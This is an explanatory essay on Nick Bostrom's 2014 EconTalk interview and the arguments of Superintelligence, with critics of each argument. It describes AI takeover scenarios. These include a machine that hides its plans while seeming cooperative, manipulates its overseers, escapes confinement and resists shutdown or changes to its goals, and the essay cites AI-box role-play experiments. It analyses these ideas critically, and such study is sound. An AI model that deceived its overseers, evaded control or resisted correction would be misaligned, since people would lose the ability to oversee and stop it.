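# Nick Bostrom's 2014 EconTalk interview on superintelligence

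## The interview, its speakers and the book

*Nick Bostrom on Superintelligence* is episode 449 of EconTalk, a weekly podcast about economics in daily life. It came out on 1 December 2014 and runs for about 69 minutes. The host, the economist Russ Roberts, interviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom about his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which had appeared in Britain that July and in the United States in September. According to the programme's description, Bostrom holds that machines far more intelligent than people will threaten human existence unless people act now to reduce the risk.

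Bostrom was then director of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre he had founded at Oxford. According to his University of Oxford profile, he has a background in physics, computational neuroscience and mathematical logic as well as philosophy. A week before the EconTalk episode, he discussed the same book with the broadcaster Leo Laporte in TWiT's *Nick Bostrom* (2014).

Roberts had hosted EconTalk for thirteen years by the time of Conversations with Tyler's *Russ Roberts on Life as an Economics Educator* (2019), so the programme began around 2006. It usually covers subjects such as health care, business cycles and free trade. A philosopher discussing the end of humanity was unusual for the programme, though Roberts had discussed a similar subject once before, with an economist.

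### Roberts and Hanson on robots

That guest was Robin Hanson, who discussed a robot-driven "singularity", a sudden and drastic social change that includes much faster economic growth. Econlib (2011), the blog of EconTalk's publisher, pointed readers to the interview on 3 January 2011. The conversation lasted over 90 minutes and was Roberts's longest podcast in more than two years. Dourado, in *The behavioral economics of strong AI*, noted that the later part dealt with whole brain emulation and the collapse in the value of labour that Hanson expected to follow from it.

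Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain's structure into software that then behaves as the brain did. Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes what this would take. Someone would have to scan one person's brain in enough spatial and chemical detail to identify each cell's location, type and connections. They would also need a model of how each type of cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. If the scan and models were good enough, the software would give the same outputs as the original brain for the same inputs. In Hanson's example, you could connect the software to hands, eyes, ears and a mouth, then talk to it and give it jobs to do. You would also have to convince it that it was the copy, because its last memory would be of being the human.

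Roberts took all this seriously. "This may all sound crazy but Robin makes it actually sound plausible," he said. He still had two doubts, which Hanson later wrote up and replied to in *Roberts On Robots*, on Overcoming Bias.

One doubt concerned Hanson's case for brain emulation, which assumes that a brain is a large collection of cells that send signals to each other and are made of the same familiar parts as everything else. Hanson argued that scientists know well how these parts interact locally, even if they usually cannot calculate the large-scale results. He concluded that a good enough model of the parts and their connections must reproduce the behaviour of the whole. Roberts called this reductionist and asked whether everyone accepted it. "Being a religious person," he said, "I'm capable of imagining something that is not observable."

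Hanson's conclusion concerns only behaviour, so someone could believe in an immaterial soul and still accept it, as long as the soul didn't affect which signals leave the brain. For the objection to rule out emulation, the unobservable thing would have to change what people say and do in ways that no model of the cells could capture. The phrase "good enough" is probably the weaker part of Hanson's argument, because it leaves open how fine the scan must be and whether anyone will ever manage it.

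The other doubt was about wages, a subject Roberts knew well. Hanson argued that when a very elastic supply of something gets cheaper fast, its price usually falls. (Supply is elastic when a small change in price causes a large change in the quantity supplied.) If trillions of immigrants willing to work for a dollar an hour were waiting offshore, he said, and a country let in as many as wanted to come, wages there would drop to about a dollar an hour. Cheap robots should do the same to wages for the tasks that robots do. Roberts did not accept that plentiful immigrants lower wages. He also objected that some kinds of labour are complementary to the new workers, so some people's pay would rise, and he pointed to "complicated secondary effects". Hanson replied that, all things considered, wages were still likely to fall.

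Hanson thought the wage question was easier to settle because it was a straightforward application of standard economic theory, and he invited other economists to give their views. A listener commenting at Econlib mentioned a historical case that Hanson could have used. Early farmers seem to have been shorter and worse nourished than hunter-gatherers because farming let people reproduce faster. Emulations would reproduce even faster, as quickly as someone could buy computers to run them.

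### The argument of the book

Bostrom's book covers several routes to the machines that worry him, including emulation. It defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A machine that outdid the best humans at physics, programming, business strategy and persuasion would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it is better than people at only one thing. The definition is about performance and leaves open whether such a machine would be conscious.

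An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. A pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would not count if civilisation recovered. Because the damage from a mistake with superintelligence could be permanent, Bostrom treats it as different in kind from the mistakes people learn from.

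The argument connecting the two ideas has four steps, beginning with feasibility. Bostrom does not claim to know when machines will reach human-level intelligence. It could take years, most of the century, or several centuries. But once they do, he expects superintelligence to follow surprisingly quickly, in a transition he calls the takeoff.

The argument about power rests on a premise that Bostrom (2009) had already set out in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as the later book. Humans dominate the Earth because of their brains, he wrote, and owe little to their muscles or teeth. Human brain power is also arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If so, a machine with far more of it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. But the essay also credits brains with social organisation and the accumulation of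 technical advances, which took a great many brains a very long time. The claim that one machine could do as much by itself therefore needs a separate argument.

Bostrom then argues that the machine's goals need not be ours. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) describes his best-known illustration, the paper-clip maximiser. Someone programs a machine to get as many paper clips as possible. It starts by collecting them, then works out that it would get more if it were smarter, so it improves its own algorithm. As its power grows, it buys paper clips, steals them and perhaps turns the whole Earth into a factory for them. Nobody in the story is malicious, but the designers chose a goal that seemed harmless, and a very capable machine pursued it without the common sense that would have made a person stop.

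The last step is that before people build a superintelligence, they must solve the control problem of ensuring that it does what its makers intend. Bostrom opens the book with a fable about this, in which some sparrows decide to find an owl chick and raise it as their servant. Only one of them, a bad-tempered bird called Scronkfinkle, suggests working out how to tame an owl first. The others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle.

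The conclusion can matter even to someone less sure of it than the word "will" in EconTalk's description suggests. Suppose a sceptic gives a 70% chance that superintelligence is feasible, a 70% chance that it could then take over, and a 70% chance that its goals would then be bad for people if nobody had solved control. The product is about 34%. The numbers are only an illustration, but they show why Bostrom can ask for work on control without proving that disaster is coming. If any one of the three probabilities were tiny, the product would be tiny too, so a sceptic needs to argue against only one. Roberts's doubt about the brain in 2011 challenged the first, but it bears most directly on emulation. A machine that reached high performance by some other design would not need to copy whatever Roberts thought a scan might miss.

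### The conversation in 2014

This account of the conversation relies on EconTalk's published description, which lists the subjects without timings or quotations. The description begins with Bostrom's central claim about the threat, then lists the likelihood of the worst scenarios, the strategies that might reduce the risk, and finally the implications for labour markets and for human flourishing in a world of superintelligent machines.

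Roberts returned to AI two weeks later with a guest who was much less impressed by its near-term prospects. In EconTalk's *Gary Marcus on the Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (2014), Marcus, of New York University, argued that transformative smart machines were still a long way off and that the exponential improvement so far had been in hardware, not software. He still worried about what advances in AI might do to human flourishing. Like Bostrom, he wanted precautions, and he proposed higher programming standards to prevent catastrophic errors.

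### Work and flourishing

The 2014 conversation returned to labour markets, the subject on which Roberts and Hanson had disagreed. Superintelligence makes Roberts's position harder to defend, because his point about complementary labour requires that there be tasks people do and machines do not. This is quite reasonable when robots take over only some tasks. One reader of Hanson's post pointed out that wages did not seem to drop much when machines replaced human muscle around 1900, or when computers took over clerical work in the 1980s, but both replacements were partial, and the people displaced had other work that no machine could do.

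A superintelligence is by definition better than people at nearly everything. There might still be jobs for humans, since even a superior machine cannot be everywhere at once, but the machine's running cost would limit their pay. If a machine costs two dollars an hour to run and does in that hour what takes a person four hours, an employer who cares only about cost will pay the person at most fifty cents an hour for that task. That limit would stay high only as long as computers stayed scarce and expensive, and Hanson expected them to get cheap quickly.

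Bostrom's book makes a similar comparison with horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more useful for a long time, but cars and tractors then replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s. The book does allow that people would keep some work where customers prefer a human.

But low wages do not have to mean poverty, because people, unlike horses, can own things. Bostrom notes in the book that if humans still owned the capital, their total income could grow enormously even with no wages. That income might not be widely shared, since many people own very little. The reader who brought up the history of wages expected that voters would not let all the gains go to capital, and that the robots might even end up in public ownership, like the beaches in California.

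All of these hopeful versions assume that property law still binds whoever or whatever has the most power, so the answer to Roberts's question about wages depends on the answer to Bostrom's question about control. A machine that had taken over the world to make paper clips would have no reason to pay dividends. The sparrows in the fable are thinking about flourishing too when they imagine "how easy life would be" with an owl to build their nests and give them time for leisure, and they may well be right if they can tame the owl.

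## Whether a superintelligence is feasible and could take over

Roberts's doubt in 2011 about copying a brain applies to only one of the five routes to superintelligence in Bostrom's book. The other four are artificial intelligence built from scratch, biological improvement of human brains, brain-computer interfaces, and networks or organisations that make groups of people more capable. Bostrom argues that if one route fails, people may still reach superintelligence by another.

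Some of these routes probably don't lead very far. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, the researcher Katja Grace summarised how hard Bostrom thinks progress on each would be. Better diet and public health bring steeply diminishing returns. Genetic enhancement is limited by how long children take to grow up. The world already puts a vast effort into making organisations work better, yet productivity rises only a couple of percent a year. The argument that superintelligence is feasible therefore depends mostly on emulation and AI, and anyone who rules out emulation has to judge it mainly on AI.

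Bostrom also argues that human intelligence is not a natural upper limit. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs about two billion cycles in that time. A computer can also fill a warehouse, whereas a brain has to fit inside a skull, and the computer's owner can copy its software onto another machine. These hardware advantages don't prove that anyone can write the software, because a faster processor doesn't fix a bad program. But if someone did match human thought on a computer, there would be no obvious reason for progress to stop there.

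### What experts expected

The book's evidence about dates comes partly from a survey that Bostrom ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and their median estimates for when such a machine would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of such a machine existing, and within thirty.

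| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Far beyond humans within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
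| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticises this sample because only 29 of the 170 were leading experts, while the largest group came from conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), whose participants were already committed to pursuing it. The criticism matters less for the dates, since the most-cited authors gave a median of 2050, only ten years later than the AGI participants. It matters much more for what happens afterwards, where the AGI participants gave a 90% chance of superintelligence within thirty years and the most-cited authors gave 50%. None of the most-cited authors chose emulation when asked which research approaches might contribute most, while 46% of the AGI participants did.

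Even the dates deserve little weight. Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. Later surveys did not show experts converging on an answer either. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers who in 2016 gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2062 moved that date to 2076 when asked again in 2019. The surveys are decent evidence that many researchers thought such machines feasible, since only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said that the chance would never reach 50%.

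### How fast a takeoff could go

Bostrom calls the takeoff from human-level machines to superintelligence slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely. His own survey gives this view limited support, since the median respondent put only a 10% chance on superintelligence within two years of human-level machines. The speed matters because a government could pass laws and build new institutions during a twenty-year takeoff, but would have to rely on existing preparations if the takeoff lasted a weekend.

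The book describes the speed with a simple relation:

**Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance**

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. In symbols, dI/dt = O/R.

Suppose human-level intelligence is 1 and recalcitrance is 2, so that two units of effort for a year raise intelligence by one unit. If a system starts at that level and people supply one unit of effort, it gains half a unit a year and reaches 6 after ten years. If instead the system does all the work of improving itself, and its effort equals its intelligence, then dI/dt = I/2, so I = e^(t/2). Its intelligence doubles about every 1.4 years and reaches about 148 after ten years.

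This is an intelligence explosion, a takeoff driven by machines that improve machine intelligence. But the example depends on recalcitrance staying at 2. If every gain makes the next one harder, so that R = 2I, then dI/dt is again one half, and the self-improving system reaches 6 after ten years, just as it did when people did the work. If gains instead make later gains easier, growth is faster than exponential. Nobody can use the relation alone to predict which of these will happen. Grace calls it true by definition. It also assumes that intelligence can be measured in units, which Bostrom never provides. It isn't clear whether a computer that forecasts the weather twice as far ahead is twice as intelligent.

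So Bostrom needs reasons to expect more effort and less resistance. He expects human-level AI to attract money and researchers, which would raise optimization power. He also thinks recalcitrance could be low because a project can buy far more hardware and because a machine that reads well could quickly absorb what people have written. The feedback in the example begins later, at what he calls crossover, when the system contributes more to its own improvement than people do.

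Grace thought the most controversial part of the argument was the claim that a project would soon reach crossover, and she did not find the argument convincing. She used Google as an example of why crossover might be far away. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching. This saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement takes only about 0.05% less time. The feedback would be strong only if Google supplied nearly everything its staff depend on. Grace also looked for evidence that more funding speeds up research. Rich countries' funding for renewable energy research jumped around 1980, but the measures of progress she found showed surprisingly little connection with it.

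A good objection to the reading argument, from a comment under her post, is that a machine that could read very fast would presumably have read most of the internet on its way to human level. This is roughly what happened. Developers trained language models on huge amounts of online text well before those models could do most professional work, and bought a great deal of hardware along the way. Online text and extra hardware are therefore partly used up as sources of sudden growth, though better algorithms could still provide one.

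### From a lead to a takeover

A fast takeoff might give whoever finishes it first a very large lead. That lead would count as a decisive strategic advantage only if it were enough for complete world domination. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The participant thought this requirement was too high, because a project might need to control only the right part of the world, such as its armies, and could steal much of what it lacked.

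The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought theft on the necessary scale was unlikely without a very rapid change. AI looked better suited to production than to war, he argued, and a firm that became economically dominant would more likely have its assets seized. He allowed that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% if a resource such as AI research suddenly became far more valuable, though he did not think this very likely. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if most of the world did not expect them.

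Grace's *Superintelligence 8* summarises how Bostrom imagines the takeover. Researchers first build a "seed" AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. It then takes over most of that work and goes through an intelligence explosion. Next it secretly makes a long-term plan while appearing cooperative, and escapes human control if necessary. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the start so that they can't resist.

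Bostrom lists six abilities that would help a machine take over: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He calls an ability a superpower only if the machine is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. The machine wouldn't need all six at the start, because if it were very good at AI research, it could use that to develop the others.

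Social manipulation is especially important because a program on a computer could use it to get people to act for it in the physical world, where many people assume it can't do anything. A machine that understood its overseers much better than they understood it could learn what each of them wanted, win their trust, and give them good reasons to do what suited it. It could also pay people, or advise a government that already had an army.

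Participants in Grace's discussion argued over whether the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires show how an AI takeover might work. One said that a few hundred men with better technology had defeated millions. Others replied that disease and many local rebels had helped the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for forecasting AI progress, thought the rebels made the comparison stronger. He suggested that an AI takeover could look like a war between human factions, with a machine advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge.

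The comparison with the Spanish shows that a small group can win without having most of the strength. But the Spanish were people dealing with other people, and Spain could send more of them. A machine's human allies might also be able to switch it off, at least early on. A persuasive machine would still need a large and lasting advantage over everyone who might oppose it, although persuasion makes a takeover easier to imagine.

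### Whether intelligence brings power

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought Bostrom too readily inferred power from intelligence. His review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis 2014), attributed to Bostrom the view that human-level AI would fairly soon lead to an "almost omnipotent" machine. Bostrom points out that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular increase in power. Davis answered that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had brought no such gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, and Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse but has not gained control of the world.

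Rob Bensinger, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, objected in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Davis had overstated Bostrom's claims. Bostrom never says that intelligence can be infinite, that it would bring omnipotence, or that general intelligence is easy to build. The correction is fair, because a machine could be far from omnipotent and still defeat its opponents. But it doesn't answer the elephant example, which counts against the weaker claim too. If a large gain in intelligence can bring almost no extra power, Bostrom needs to explain why the next gain would be different.

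The best explanation probably starts with humans' ability to pass on what they learn in detail, which elephants lack. Each human generation can therefore build on the discoveries of the last. A commenter in Grace's reading group asked why general intelligence should get the credit for this, when the decisive change may have been in storing and communicating information. That weakens Bostrom's account of human history, but it may support his conclusion, since software can store exact records and share them with every copy of itself. A machine would also start with human technology.

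Physical work would still take time. The writer Kevin Kelly argued that faster thinking would speed up progress only a little, because slower processes would soon become the bottleneck. In a related argument in the online magazine Persuasion, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama said that intelligence is only one of many inputs to economic growth. A machine that could design a better factory in a second would still have to wait for people to build it. These delays would slow a takeover that depended on new industry, but they would do much less to stop one that relied on hacking or persuasion, because the machines and people it needed would already exist.

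### Whether the change would be sudden

Hanson accepted that machines could replace most human work but rejected a sudden takeover. He had debated this with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky since late 2008. Hanson expects many teams to make small improvements and to copy or trade most of them, so no single project would pull far ahead. In his review of Bostrom's book, he again doubted that one project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. He also asked why the explosion argument doesn't apply to other tools that help people make better tools. Decades earlier, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had proposed a set of computer tools that would rapidly improve itself. Computers did make people more productive, but nobody used them to take over the world.

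The best reply is that Engelbart's tools still needed people for most of the work. As long as people do half of a job, making the machine's half instantaneous can only double the speed. If machines do all of it, that limit disappears. Hanson's argument is therefore strong up to crossover and weaker after it, and nobody knows whether one project would reach crossover well before the others. His gradual path isn't necessarily safe either, since many machines owned by competing companies could leave people with little influence even if no single machine took over. However, in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said he expected to see concrete signs of problems before it was too late. Those signs might not appear if a machine could hide its intentions well enough, as in Bostrom's stage of secret preparation.

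In *My Superintelligence Skepticism*, the economist Bryan Caplan agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually, but was surprised that Hanson found it plausible at all. Caplan argued that self-reinforcing processes usually level off, and that very clever people don't use their cleverness to become steadily cleverer until nobody can understand them. This levelling off corresponds to the numerical example in which recalcitrance rises with intelligence, so self-improvement causes no explosion.

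Caplan first published the post in September 2013, before Bostrom's book, and a reader at Econlib (2013) replied that people enhance their own intelligence with pencil and paper, computers and good organisations. On this view, people have been improving themselves for centuries, though mostly through things outside their heads. But an AI project can edit the AI's code, add hardware and run many copies, and a person can't do the equivalent with her own brain. Human experience is therefore weak evidence about how soon the returns to improving an AI would diminish. They might still diminish eventually, but Bostrom needs them to hold up only until the machine is well past human level.

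Sebastian Benthall, who studies information and data policy, gave a more mathematical reason to expect limits. A takeover requires a machine to predict its surroundings well, including the people in them. Benthall modelled the machine as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with some probabilities and updates them as evidence comes in. Better code can bring such a reasoner closer to the best conclusion its evidence allows, but not beyond it. For example, if its evidence shows only that a coin is fair, no rewrite of its software will give it a better than even chance of predicting the next toss.

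Benthall concluded that policy should concentrate on who has access to data and storage. But his result limits only self-modification, and a machine connected to the internet could also collect more data, run experiments or buy computing power. It would not need perfect predictions to beat people, only better ones than theirs. His argument is most persuasive against a machine that becomes superintelligent over a weekend in a sealed room, and less persuasive against a project that already has many data centres and a billion users.

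### Capability in late 2026

Since 2014, it has become much harder to doubt that a superintelligence is feasible. QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

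Models have also settled questions that mathematicians could not. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) discussed OpenAI's AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems, in "The Mathocalypse". GeekRadar (December 2026) reported in "OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere" that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

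Mathematics is only one subject, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires performance far beyond humans in nearly all subjects. The Remote Labor Index is closer to the survey's question about professions. It measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. "Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the measure and reported 2.5% for the best agent. "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

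By that measure, the model still falls short on more than half of the projects, and the projects include only remote work. These results don't establish that superintelligence exists, but they make it difficult to argue that original intellectual work requires something uniquely human. An estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 now looks cautious.

The scores leave the question of takeover much more open, because they come from freelance projects where the client wants the agent to succeed, whereas people would try to stop a takeover. They also don't measure how fast intelligence is growing, since a modest improvement can lift a model over the standard on many projects at once. Anthropic's table gives GPT-6 Astra about 21% on the same index, so one company's model can be well ahead on a benchmark, but such a lead is far short of the combined capacity of civilisation.

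The writer Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, argued that takeover scenarios began as answers to a hypothetical question, and that many people started to expect superintelligence after ChatGPT appeared. This change is reasonable for capability, where there is now a lot of evidence. Expecting a takeover would require evidence about self-improvement and about contests between AI and people.

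There is some evidence that machines help improve machines. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He also outlined legislation under which laboratories would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These delays would make little sense if the models contributed nothing. But crossover requires the models to contribute more than everyone else combined, and they could help a laboratory a great deal long before that.

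## Whether it would have goals and could be controlled

Benchmarks measure what a model can do when given a task, so a sceptic can accept all the scores and ask why a machine would want anything. Roberts was still discussing machine desires in 2023. The answer to the sceptic's question depends on what "goal" means, because people use the word for at least three different things.

A goal can be a felt desire, like a thirsty person's wish for water, or an objective that a designer assigns, like a score that engineers train a program to raise. It can also be an outcome that a system keeps steering towards even when circumstances change. A thermostat steers a room towards 20 degrees without feeling cold. A chess program steers towards checkmate, and if you block one route it finds another.

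Bostrom's argument requires only that a machine steer events toward some outcome. Whether the machine is conscious makes very little difference to how dangerous it is, though it matters a lot for how people should treat it. If a machine takes all the world's steel to make paper clips, people lose the steel whether or not the machine feels anything. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) even allows for an "optimization process" so alien that nothing in it resembles human beliefs or desires.

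A thermostat steers towards a temperature, but it never stops anyone from unplugging it. Bostrom's argument applies to a machine that can also predict, plan far ahead and choose among many different means. So asking whether a machine would want things amounts to asking whether people will build machines that steer towards distant outcomes in this way. They have a commercial reason to, since a company that gives an AI a week-long project wants it to get round obstacles without asking for help each time.

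### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom separates final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help achieve something else. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He therefore disagrees with the many people who expect a very intelligent machine to see that turning the world into paper clips is stupid.

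Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to an end. He illustrates this with a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, there might be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but a machine could plan superbly without being able to understand them.

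The thesis has some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about what is possible, not how likely a particular company is to build a machine with a terrible goal. Someone could accept it and still think that such machines will be rare. A brain emulation, for example, might inherit the motives of the person it copies.

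### Why different goals lead to similar means

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping their final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources. The paper-clip story combines this claim with the orthogonality thesis.

1. A company builds an AI to run its factory and assigns it the objective of making as many paper clips as possible. Suppose that the machine really does steer towards this.
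2. The machine becomes far better at planning. By the orthogonality thesis, its final goal can stay the same. It may understand perfectly well that the owners wanted only as many clips as they could sell, but understanding this doesn't make it care.
3. It looks for ways to make more clips. Here instrumental convergence comes in, because more metal, energy and computing power would all help, as they would with almost any large project.
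4. It works out that people might switch it off or change its goal. Either would mean fewer clips, so it has a reason to prevent both.
5. If it gains a decisive strategic advantage, it can act on these reasons. It then has no use for people except as material, and it has some reason to fear their interference.

In Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom said that most possible final goals seem to have similar implications.

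Asking for fewer paperclips doesn't obviously help. Suppose the goal is to make exactly 32, and the machine assigns a 99.9% probability to having succeeded. If each check halves the remaining probability of failure, the next check raises the probability of success by 0.05 percentage points. Each later check adds half as much as the one before, but the gain never reaches zero. Unless checking has a downside or the machine has a better option, it will keep checking and might acquire more resources to do so.

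The convergence claim has exceptions. An agent might change its final goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with reliable expert advisers might not need to be clever itself. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. He also concedes that when an agent may face others as powerful as itself, the reasons become complicated in ways nobody fully understands.

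### Whether anyone would build the paper-clip machine

The first step of the story is the easiest to doubt, because it assumes that engineers would give a powerful machine a simple goal with no limits. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argued that even "maximize paperclips" is not simple, because it leaves open whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that snap when used. If a clip has to be of some use to count, the machine needs to leave some paper in the world and some people to use the clips.

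Engineers can't settle all such questions in advance, so a machine with a complex goal would have to learn what the goal is. But learning requires a standard of success, and a standard for judging a final goal looks like a deeper final goal. Petersen tries to avoid this problem by using coherence as the standard, meaning how well all the machine's beliefs and aims fit together. People seem to do something similar. When Scrooge comes to value warm company over money, his values change, and most readers think he has learned something.

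Petersen then argues that coherence leads to ethics. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. Software can copy and alter itself, so a machine would find no sharp line between its future self and a separate descendant. It would also find no sharp line between its own aims and its makers' aims, or between its makers' aims and everyone else's. He thinks that making all these aims fit together would more or less be ethical reasoning.

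The backward step is the weak one. People know that natural selection shaped them to pass on their genes, and they use contraception anyway. A machine could likewise know exactly why its makers wanted paper clips and not act on those reasons. Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. He also admits that if someone could specify a clip exactly, by alloy, shape and size, and this simple goal were enough to produce a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble."

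Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, made a broader criticism in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He thought the classic arguments relied on fuzzy concepts such as "goals" and "optimisation power", and on toy examples that were hard to connect with how people build AI. He accepted the orthogonality thesis, but denied that engineers first make a machine intelligent and then choose its goal.

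His example is a cleaning robot whose engineers reward it for removing dust. In simulation, it throws out dusty valuables and rips open cushions to reach the dust inside. The engineers see this long before the robot is superintelligent, and nobody buys such a robot. To make one that people consider good at cleaning, the engineers have to get its goals roughly right along the way.

Garfinkel also rejected inferring which goals are probable from what most possible goals are like. He pointed out that most possible ways to build an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but nobody expects to fly in one built that way. What we should expect depends on the process that selects the design. This is a strong point, and it means we can learn little about the machines people will make by counting possible goals. Garfinkel was also right to doubt that AI would take every instruction literally. Developers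 now train language models on human writing and feedback, and the models usually interpret ordinary requests sensibly.

But engineers select for what they can observe. Garfinkel discussed an AI that plans cities, where a bad plan might look fine for years. Developers might get its goals close enough to right that people would use it, but not close enough to be safe. He also considered that training might produce a goal that matches the assigned objective only in situations that occur in training, though he found the theory behind this unclear. Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* also starts from today's development methods, and concludes that they would probably lead to disaster if they produced powerful enough systems and nobody took specific countermeasures. This argument is better than the paper-clip story because it doesn't require anyone to choose a silly goal.

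### The control problem

In his book, Bostrom divides possible solutions to the control problem into two groups. Capability control limits what a machine can do, for example by cutting it off from the outside world. Motivation selection shapes the machine's goals so that it would not do harm even if it could.

Bostrom puts more weight on motivation selection because he thinks limits on what an AI can do can only be temporary. A machine that nobody can communicate with is safe but useless, and once people act on its answers, it can influence the world through them. In five role-playing exercises, Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk a different person each time into letting it out. Three of the five did. This is weak evidence, since nobody published the conversations and the players had little to lose, but a superintelligence would probably be more persuasive than a human.

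Shaping a machine's goals is difficult because a goal can sound harmless and have a terrible solution. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence with the goal of making people smile could paralyse their facial muscles. A mistake like this would be hard to correct because the machine would have a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal. Limits are still useful because they give people time to find mistakes while a machine is too weak to resist.

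### Pulling the plug

The simplest form of capability control is an off switch. In January 2015, a few weeks after the EconTalk episode, NPR's Scott Simon asked Bostrom whether people could just pull the plug on a computer that got "too cheeky", or smash its hard drive (transcript in KVPR's *Experts Petition To Keep Computers On Humanity's Side*). Bostrom agreed that this would certainly work at the time and said he saw no present danger.

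Bostrom gave two reasons why switching the machine off might stop working. The first was dependence, as with the internet, which people rely on so heavily that it is no longer clear where its off switch is. The second was that a machine as smart as a person could anticipate people's actions and take countermeasures. He said humanity's great advantage is that it makes the first move, but that it would have to get superintelligence right on the first try.

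People can depend on a machine too much to turn it off, even if it is neither hostile nor very clever. A hospital that runs on software can't turn it off for a week, however badly the software behaves. Countermeasures against shutdown are more speculative, because they require a machine that plans to keep running. Such planning may also be avoidable. Petersen cites work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who argued that engineers could design even a superintelligent learner that lets people stop it with a "big red button" and doesn't learn to disable the button. If they are right, shutdown would work because of what the machine aims for, so this too is partly motivation selection.

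### Good behaviour as evidence

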